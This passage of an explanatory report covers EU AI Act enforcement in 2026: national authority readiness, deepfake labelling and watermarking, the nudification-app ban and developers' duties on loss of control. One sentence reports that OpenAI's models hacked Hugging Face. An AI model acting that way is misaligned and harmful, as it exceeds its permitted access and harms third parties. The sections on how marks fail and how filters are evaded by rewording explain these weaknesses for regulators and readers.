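The Commission can fine a model provider and, in serious cases, require it to take the model off the market. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have reason to take these powers seriously because they have subsidiaries, staff and paying customers in Europe. A company with no money in Europe might not pay a fine, and the AI Office's inspectors can't visit it because the Omnibus lets them enter business premises only within the EU.

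For AI systems, the Omnibus also gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. These include the power to have internet companies restrict access to a website if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent power and direct their measures at the provider.

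The rules are even harder to enforce against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Next Web pointed to Kimi K3 as a case where open weights would complicate enforcement. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, copies would remain on computers all over Europe. The authorities could still act against European companies that use those copies in their products, but only if those companies breached their own duties.

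#### If a company withdraws its product

A company can also avoid the law by staying out of the EU or leaving it, but a company that leaves remains liable for earlier breaches. For AI systems, the AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds another developer's model into a product for European customers counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. The company must then produce documentation for a model it did not train, which may be impossible without the developer's help. In practice, the rule discourages European firms from using such models.

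A company whose products Europeans want can therefore bargain by threatening to withdraw. Withdrawal would be expensive for the largest developers, which would give up a market of about 450 million people.

### Which member states were ready

The AI Office can't do the work of missing national authorities, and many governments were late in setting theirs up. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which investigates products and punishes breaches, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

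In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found. The Future of Life Institute published a fuller count on 17 June:

| Progress by 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Had named both authorities (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
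| Had a bill, an announcement or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Had named neither (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

There appears to be no later count of all 27 countries, and this one doesn't cover budgets or staff, so the number of member states that had both named and funded their authorities by late 2026 is unknown. Some had probably caught up by then. The lower house of Poland's parliament, for example, had passed its bill a few days before the count.

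The middle row also groups countries in very different situations. Spain has had a dedicated AI supervisory agency since 2023 and lacked only a notifying authority. Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, were still working on the laws that would designate their authorities.

Even the top row is open to dispute. The Institute lists Denmark as ready because a law that took effect in August 2025 named the Danish Agency for Digital Government as the coordinating authority. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to file complaints. Perhaps the 2025 law covered only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time, and the transparency rules needed another law.

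By October, attention had moved to how the new authorities would act. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel argued that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that member states compared their experiences of market surveillance and the bans at an AI Board meeting in November.

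#### What the gaps mean in practice

Small companies and deployers benefit most when a country has no authority able to enforce the rules. The AI Office can pursue OpenAI over unmarked images whether or not Austria has such an authority. But enforcement against an Austrian company that publishes unlabelled deepfakes, or a small Austrian firm that sells an undressing app, depends on Austria having an authority with the power to act.

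Authorities in other member states can help to some extent. An Italian authority can act against an app on sale in Italy even if its maker is in Vienna, and must alert the other member states if the problem extends beyond Italy. An authority in each of those states must then follow up in its own country.

The gaps also affect the AI Office's own cases. A national authority that suspects a large AI company of a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. Under the Omnibus, these requests go through each country's single point of contact, so a country without one can't properly use the procedure. The office also relies on national authorities to assist its inspections.

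Christoph sees central enforcement as an advantage of the rules on general-purpose models because it avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Enforcement of that law is shared among 27 national systems, and critics say some authorities apply it inconsistently or with too few resources. Enforcement of the AI Act is similarly fragmented for most AI products, but governments have more time to prepare for the largest part of that work because the high-risk rules were postponed.

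### The dispute with Washington

Most of the companies the AI Office supervises most closely are American, and the US government objected to European technology rules well before August 2026. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology companies. In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American firms. His threat did not single out the AI Act. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory.

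Meta refused to sign the General-purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act itself. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that did sign. Refusing is legal, but the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. European companies objected too, so it is hard to describe the dispute purely as Europe against America. Airbus and the French model developer Mistral were among a group that asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause parts of the Act for two years.

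The charge of discrimination has little basis in the text of the law, which sets the same computing threshold and duties for Mistral as for OpenAI. In practice, though, the burden falls mostly on foreign companies. The Next Web observed that the Act will "overwhelmingly police non-European companies", because Europe has no industry-leading developer of its own. The Commission could more easily answer the charge if it were also seen to enforce the rules against a European company.

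By autumn 2026, the argument had widened to whether there should be international AI rules at all. Trump had called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and Washington opposed international regulation on the grounds that it slows innovation. At a conference, Virkkunen acknowledged that opposition and replied that good regulation creates the trust innovation depends on, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report. Virkkunen also said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the proposal, and the EU has backed it.

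Some American politicians do not share the White House's view. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance for talks with Congress but expected them to take time.

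American pressure may already affect what the Commission is willing to do. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported in late September that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation with new rules, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. But the Commission has not offered American companies an exemption from the existing rules, and in the autumn it sent its questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic.

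## How the deepfake labelling rules work

Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the rules on deepfakes, is about deception by AI in general, so it also covers chatbots, ordinary AI-made images and some AI-written text. Its main duties are:

| Duty | Who must act | When | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | At the latest when the exchange starts | It is already obvious |
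| Put machine-readable marks in AI output and offer a way to detect them | Provider | From the day the system goes on the market | Routine editing and minor changes |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | At the latest when someone first sees or hears them | Art and satire need only a less intrusive label |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | At the latest when someone first reads it | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

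Each duty also has an exception for law enforcement. A further rule requires deployers to tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by physical features, for example when a camera groups museum visitors by age.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

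### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule applies to two-way exchanges. It does not cover a spam filter, or a tool that drafts replies for a customer-service worker who properly reviews and sends them.

The European Commission says one prominent notice at the start is usually enough. Including a line in the terms of service or calling the chatbot an "assistant" does not meet the requirement. AI companions and chatbots that give health or financial advice will probably need to repeat the notice, because their users may form an attachment or rely on bad advice. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks.

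AI agents are a harder case because they can contact people who never chose to use AI. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table must disclose that it is AI and whom it represents. If a provider can't predict whom its agent will contact, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

The Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the other party is AI, and it isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not.

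### Marks that software can read

Providers of generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. They must also give people a way to detect the marks. The marking duty is much broader than the one on deepfakes, because it also covers content that would fool nobody, such as an AI-made picture of a dragon.

Routine editing is exempt from marking. The European Commission's examples include grammar correction, noise reduction, red-eye removal, blurring faces, translating a text and colouring a black-and-white photo. A change must be marked if it affects the content's meaning, style or intent. AI-written summaries need a mark, and so do photos in which AI has replaced a face or changed the shape of someone's body. Photo-editing software may therefore have to mark only some of its output.

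The rule also exempts source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and some technical documents that stay within a company.

The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December and covered only the requirements to mark AI-generated content and make it detectable. So an older chatbot that also makes images still had to identify itself as AI from 2 August.

Content from before 2 August does not need to be marked or labelled retroactively, but text on matters of public interest still needs a label if it was generated before that date and published later.

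### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) of the Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that looks or sounds like "existing" people, places, objects, entities or events, and that someone would wrongly take for genuine. The creator need not have intended to deceive anyone.

The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. A realistic video of an invented person can be a deepfake, because such a person could plausibly exist. This fits the purpose of the law, since a video of an invented eyewitness can mislead people as effectively as a fake video of a real politician. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and a company could use that to challenge the guidelines in court.

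Deployers must also consider everyone who is likely to see the content. If the expected audience includes children or elderly people, the content may need a label even if it would fool only them.

#### Retouched photos

A portrait with corrected colours and softer lighting is not a deepfake. Removing a passer-by from the background usually doesn't make a photo one either, but that depends on what the picture is for. Substantial changes to the background of a news photo may mislead readers about what happened. An advert can show a real car in front of an AI-made landscape without a label, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the car itself look better than it is, the advert is a deepfake.

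#### A cloned voice in an advert

An advert that uses a cloned celebrity voice to recommend a product is a deepfake, because a person's voice counts as part of their likeness. The celebrity's consent may make the advert lawful under other rules, but listeners still need to know that the voice is artificial.

The advertising agency is normally the deployer. A client that orders the advert but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not responsible for the label. An audiobook that uses a cloned voice for a fictional character needs no label if it does not deceive listeners about who is narrating.

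#### A satirical video

A realistic AI video that mocks a politician is still a deepfake, but its maker can disclose that it is AI-generated in a way that doesn't spoil the joke, for example in the credits or beside the video. This option applies only if the satire is evident to the audience. If viewers could mistake the video for news, it needs the standard label. A cartoon of the same politician would probably need no label, because nobody would take it for real footage.

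#### A private joke

Someone who makes a deepfake of a friend for fun does not have to label it. The European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity. An influencer who regularly earns money from such videos is acting professionally and must label them.

The company behind the image generator must still put a machine-readable mark in the friend's picture. The social media platform only hosts the file, so Article 50 does not require it to label the picture. Very large platforms may still have to act under the DSA, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the ways to reduce systemic risks.

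### What the label looks like

People must be able to notice the label without special software, so deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers a free EU icon with the letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated" and another adds "modified". In user tests across several member states, icons with an added word were easier to notice and understand. Companies that sign the code can use their own label if it meets the same specifications.

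The icon should appear on the content itself, for example in the top right corner of an image. A video needs it at the beginning, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals, since people may join late or share only a clip. An audio deepfake normally begins with a short spoken disclaimer.

### AI-written text on matters of public interest

The rule for text is narrower. It applies only to text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It covers an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page, but not an AI-written novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

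Publishers can avoid the label if a person reviews the text before publication and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission requires the reviewer to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Neither a spell-check nor a review by another AI system is enough. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites an article after an editor approves it.

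A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers, provided that an editor has checked it properly. This exception does not cover images, so if the article contains a deepfake photo, the newspaper must label the photo however carefully the editor reviewed it.

This makes the rule most relevant to websites that publish AI-written news without checking it. The rule will be hard to enforce, because an authority can't tell from an article whether anyone reviewed it. Signatories that are not established media companies must describe their review procedures and the staff assigned to them, but they don't have to keep a record for each article.

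### How the technical marks work

No single marking method is reliable enough for most content, so the European Commission's code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, since it can't carry metadata. Providers may add fingerprinting or logging but can't rely on either alone.

#### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photo. Under the code, the metadata must record that AI made or altered the content, and the provider must digitally sign the metadata. The signature lets software check who issued the metadata and whether anyone has changed it since.

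The code doesn't prescribe a particular technology, but according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, only C2PA meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. C2PA is an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

#### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it consists of slight changes to the pixels that people can't see but software can recognise. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, in which an encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture and a matching decoder checks for it later.

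Text is harder to watermark because there are no pixels to adjust. A common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words.

The count becomes more reliable as the text gets longer. Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with about 50% in ordinary text. A 20-token watermarked text would then have 13 favoured tokens, and an ordinary text of that length would have at least that many about 13% of the time. A 200-token watermarked text would have 130, which fewer than one in 10,000 equally long ordinary texts would reach. The code therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, but anticipates a lower limit as methods improve.

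#### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is a short description of a file that the provider calculates and stores when its system creates the file. Software can later calculate the fingerprint of a suspicious picture and look for a close match. Logging means keeping the output itself, which is more practical for text. *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, notes that the code requires that both methods protect privacy but doesn't explain in detail how.

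#### Detectors

Signatories must offer a free detector for every type of mark they use, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is finished. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories can restrict the detectors for them to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

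For now, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a simple public mark that software can read to identify which company's detector to use.

A detector that looks for marks can only find those it was built to recognise. A negative result doesn't show that a person made the content, because the mark may have disappeared or the generator may never have added one. Forensic detectors look instead for traces that AI leaves in unmarked content, but according to the code, they are not mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

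### How the marks fail

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. As Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains, it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file. Watermarks and fingerprints last longer but have weaknesses of their own:

| What happens to the file | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | May disappear, or the signature may no longer match the picture | Usually survives a small crop, but a large one may remove too much of the pattern | May no longer match if much of the picture is gone |
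| Compression | Disappears if the software or website discards it | Usually survives light compression, but heavy compression can erase it | Usually still matches |
| Screenshot or re-recording | Disappears, because the result is a new file | May survive, but noise and distortion weaken it | May still match, with more errors |
| Generation with an open model on the user's own computer | The user can leave it out | The user can often switch it off | The developer has nothing to compare, because it never receives the file |

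Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark by replacing many of the words that the watermarking method favours, and it can also prevent a match with a log of the original text.

Using several methods helps because they fail in different circumstances. If a screenshot removes the metadata, a watermark or fingerprint may still lead back to the original record. Engineers call this link a soft binding. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026) presents a benchmark of both methods for images, audio and video. Earlier benchmarks, such as WAVES for images and AudioMarkBench for audio, each covered a single medium.

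*SynthID-Image*, a paper by Google's developers, reports that the company's watermark set a new standard for robustness across a wide range of alterations. However, the developers were testing their own product, and the European code does not yet provide a common test for comparing it with others. Signatories must test their marks against cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. They can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The code sets no minimum score, such as the share of watermarks that must survive a screenshot.

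Without a minimum score, regulators will have to decide case by case how many errors are too many. Even a low error rate can matter when a platform checks many pictures. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry an AI watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pictures would flag 9,000 pictures correctly and 990 wrongly, so about one in ten flags would be false.

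An attacker could copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photo to discredit it, so the code requires providers to test for forged marks as well as removed ones.

### Who signed the code

Companies that sign the code can more easily show that they comply with Article 50, because regulators will focus on whether they follow the code. Other companies can use different methods but must show that these are adequate, and they can expect more questions from regulators.

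The list of signatories grew from more than 180 at the end of July to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marks and 219 the section on labels, so 56 had signed both. The list includes many small companies, along with Lufthansa, Getty Images and the European Court of Auditors.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the transparency code's section on marks. Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI are not listed as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the separate General-purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign that code.

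A company that doesn't sign the code may still mark its output. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies working with Google to spread the use of its SynthID watermark. If many companies adopt the same watermark, people will need fewer detectors.

The large signatories have described their plans in varying detail:

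- Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text and that it would soon offer a detection service, Axios reported.
- Google uses SynthID and is adopting C2PA, according to Massin, who heads its government relations with the EU institutions.
- Meta said in July that it would adopt and develop marking tools, and that it would work with the AI Office to keep compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful".
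- OpenAI said it embeds "provenance signals" in its content.
- Microsoft described changes to its internal governance and risk management.

Anthropic's commitment is the most specific and covers the hardest type of content to mark. Microsoft's gives the least detail about what users will be able to check. All five statements predate the end of the grace period, so they show what the companies promised rather than whether their marks now work.

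### Whether labels can stop deliberate deception

The main objection to Article 50 is that only honest people will follow it. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to ask her parents for money will not tell them the voice is AI-generated. If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

The machine-readable mark doesn't depend on the user's honesty. A fraudster who uses a mainstream image generator gets a marked picture by default and may not know how to remove the mark. If the mark remains, platforms and journalists can detect it. The European Commission's code prohibits signatories from offering or promoting tools designed to remove marks.

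This reply is much weaker for open models. The provider of a complete open-source image generator must mark its output, but Article 50 does not require this of a developer that releases only the model. In either case, a user with some technical skill can often disable the marking. Detection also does little to help the parents on the phone, who have no file to check and little time to think.

The rules are more useful against deception by businesses that operate openly, such as an advertiser that uses a cloned voice or a website that publishes unchecked AI news. Regulators can identify these companies, and the companies have something to lose. Marks can also help when someone makes a picture as a joke and strangers later share it as real.

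Massin warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find the information they need. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. The exceptions for routine editing and reviewed text reduce the number of labels, but they also mean that readers can't assume an unlabelled article was written by a human.

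## The ban on AI-made sexual images and child abuse material

The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent started on 2 December 2026, the date the European Commission gave in its July press release. A ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material started on the same day.

### What the bans cover

The first ban, in the new text of Article 5, covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, and applies regardless of consent and even if the child does not exist. The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble to the Omnibus that wholly synthetic material also threatens children.

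"Realistic" refers to how the person looks or sounds, so a believable nude of a politician would count even if it were set on the moon. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. The intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An AI tool that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent therefore falls outside the ban, unless the picture shows sexual activity. This limit protects harmless products such as virtual fitting rooms, but it leaves out some pictures made to humiliate someone.

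Software that alters an existing nude photo breaks the first ban only if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity. Brightening the photo or replacing its background is allowed, even if the person in it never agreed.

A provider may not put an AI system on the EU market in either of these situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
- Making it is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

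A general image generator with weak safeguards can therefore be illegal even if its provider never wanted anyone to make nudes with it.

Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A designer who makes posters with an image generator that has weak safeguards does not break it, even if the tool produces a nude by accident.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a nudification app for personal, non-professional purposes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in stating that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. A business that sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own phone generally is not. He may be committing a crime under national law, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the app.

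### Which safeguards count

The preamble suggests that providers clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict what users may do, detect abuse and let people report it. No single measure is compulsory. The provider's measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, such as rewording a blocked request. After launch, providers must still correct misuse that they notice or that others report.

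The article is stricter than the preamble. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, a preamble isn't binding by itself, but authorities and courts use it to interpret the articles. The difference matters for popular tools, because a filter that misses one in 100,000 abusive requests still allows ten illegal images for every million such requests.

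Testing these safeguards creates a legal problem because testers have to try to make the forbidden material. For child abuse material, the Omnibus allows such tests where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which also protects police investigations. Whether a company can test may therefore depend on the country. For images of adults, testers can use photos of people who have agreed to take part.

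### What counts as consent

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must apply to the particular image. For example, a woman who posts a holiday photo has not consented to a nude version of it, and consent to one nude image does not cover others.

Under the preamble, a system made to generate realistic nudes of real people should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Asking the user to tick a box confirming permission would hardly be enough, since the user may have a reason to lie. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems on society, asked lawmakers to require a consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. Under the narrower Omnibus text, only systems intended for intimate material should seek consent.

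The ban has an exception for doctors, who may use AI to generate or alter intimate images for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for example in an emergency.

### Undressing apps, image generators and open models

An undressing app is the simplest case. Its purpose is to turn pictures of clothed people into nudes, so an authority doesn't need to examine its filters in detail. The provider's main defence would be to show that the app reliably obtained consent from the person in the photo.

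For a general image generator, the outcome depends on how easily people can get forbidden images and how the provider responds. If an ordinary user can get a nude of a named actress by rephrasing a request, and can do it again the next day, the result is foreseeable and reproducible. A provider is in a much better position if experts need weeks to find a weakness and the provider fixes it promptly. Most disputes will fall between these two examples.

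Responsibility for an open model depends on who changed it and how. Someone who retrains an open image generator on pornography and offers the result online as an undressing tool breaks the ban. The original developer can argue that the retraining was a significant technical modification, but this argument is weaker if users only have to switch off a filter. The ban probably does not cover a person who adapts the model at home and keeps the pictures private.

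### From the Grok affair to the ban

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok changed the negotiations a few weeks later. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that from late December, Grok generated millions of intimate images of people without their consent, and people shared them worldwide. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X and Grok.

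A group of 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) pushed for a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. On 11 March, centre-right and centre-left MEPs included it in their deal on the Omnibus. The member states added a similar ban to the Council's position two days later. Parliament's version focused on non-consensual intimate images, while the Council's focused on undressing apps and child abuse material.

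By mid-April the negotiators had agreed to cover both kinds of material. They also wanted to word the bans narrowly to avoid banning harmless systems, according to a negotiating note from the Council of the EU (2026). This helps explain why the final text has separate conditions for providers and deployers.

After the political agreement of 7 May, McNamara, who led the negotiations for Parliament with the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari, said the EU had "drawn a red line". Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* also linked the agreement to the outrage over Grok. Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc.

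The Commission can't punish xAI under the ban for the images that prompted it, because the ban did not yet apply when Grok generated them. If Grok generated such images after 2 December, the AI Office could investigate whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

### How many people the images affect

Some of the most detailed recent evidence concerns politicians. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used a Google search tool to look for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or inappropriate candid photos of women in public life. They identified 50 affected MEPs, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

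The researchers used a broad definition of "affected", and an MEP could fall into several of their categories:

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images still online | 8 |
| A page about the MEP that links to AI tools for making such images | 22 |
| Another active page, source material or a request for images | 11 |
| A search result whose content may have disappeared or never existed | 37 |
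| A search result from a site that no longer exists, for example after a seizure | 26 |

All eight MEPs in the first row were women, and they make up roughly 3% of the women in Parliament. The one-in-six figure is therefore better evidence of how often women MEPs become targets than of how many fake nudes exist.

A search by name also won't find pictures that are in private chats or have no name attached, so it gives little evidence of the risk to students or office workers. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Women make up more than nine in ten of those affected in both counts.

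Neither count measures how many undressing apps there are or how many people use them. The Omnibus refers to the "proliferation" of these apps but gives no figure. Without a figure from before December, it will be hard to tell whether the ban reduces their use.

### What other laws already covered

EU countries could already act against many of these images, but mostly after someone had made or shared them.

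| Law | What it addresses | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | AI systems that make the material | Providers, and deployers who use a system for this purpose |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | The spread of illegal content through online services | Online services, with the strictest duties for the largest |
| Criminal law | Child abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent | The offender |

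The Commission's investigation of X and Grok falls under the DSA and concerns X's duties as a very large platform. Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, whereas new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. Victims often have to find the images and report them themselves.

Criminal law applies to individuals whom the AI Act does not cover. Directive 2011/93/EU already requires member states to punish offences involving child sexual abuse material. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires them to criminalise sharing intimate images, including manipulated ones, without consent, but gives them until June 2027 to change their laws. Victims can also use national rules protecting their privacy and their right to their own image.

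The new ban's main advantage is that an authority can act against an undressing app before finding a victim or a published picture. Virkkunen argued that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

A company may now face several proceedings over the same images, which critics could object to. The Omnibus requires member states to respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same conduct, and authorities should also take earlier fines into account. This protects companies from excessive penalties, but not from the burden of answering several authorities at once.

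### The first days of the ban

The Commission's first move on 2 December was to formally ask Apple, Google and Meta, under the DSA, how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their services, as Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) also reported. The questions to Google covered its app store and its search engine. The Commission also asked whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

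Starting with these companies was practical. People often find undressing apps through app stores and search engines, according to the European Commission, and a few large companies are easier to question than many small app makers. The AI Act ban doesn't clearly apply to a store that only offers another company's app, so the DSA was the more suitable law.

The Commission also published draft guidelines on the bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. People can complain to the responsible authority or go directly to court. By 5 December, three days after the bans took effect, no authority appeared to have announced a case, a fine or the forced withdrawal of an app under them.

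### Whether the ban is too vague

Terms such as "reasonable and adequate" and "significant technical modification" give companies little certainty. A cautious provider might block legitimate nude art or medical pictures to avoid a large fine. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the bans restrict freedom of expression, but consider this justified because the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Nudes of invented adults remain legal, as do artistic works that don't realistically show a real person's intimate parts or sexual activity.

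A precise list of required filters would give companies more certainty, but it could soon go out of date as people found ways around the filters. The vague terms also matter much less for undressing apps, which are illegal because of their purpose. For general image generators, the final guidelines would be most useful if they included examples of passing and failing test results.

The digital rights network EDRi notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus, which introduced the bans, also delayed the high-risk rules and weakened or complicated safeguards on sensitive data and real-world testing. This is a reason to criticise the political bargain, but it doesn't make the bans less useful.

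### Whether it can stop anonymous operators abroad

Enforcement is the more serious problem. Most of the harm occurs on small websites, often based outside the EU, according to Shultz and colleagues. The ban applies to foreign providers that offer their apps in Europe, but authorities can't easily fine providers they can't identify.

The fines may also be small. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. The maker of an undressing app with an annual turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. An order to take the app off the market could hurt the company more.

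Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU impose duties on the app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars these apps depend on. They also want search engines to remove every result from a website once the authorities have seized it. An anonymous operator can open a new website quickly, but will earn much less if customers can't find it or pay.

They also recommend covering the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which show a woman's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. A gateway site generates no images, so its owner is probably not a provider under the AI Act. The DSA may help if the site depends on a large search engine for visitors. The new ban makes the linked app illegal, which gives the Commission a stronger reason to ask why people can still find it through the search engine.

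## What developers must do about hacking and loss of control

The AI Act requires a company that develops a model posing systemic risk to assess and reduce the danger that the model enables cyberattacks or acts outside human control. The Act does not police the hackers themselves. If a criminal uses a chatbot built on such a model to break into a hospital's computers, the police investigate the criminal under national law.

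### Article 55 and the code of practice

The AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use.
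- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay. Most of the detail is in the General-purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

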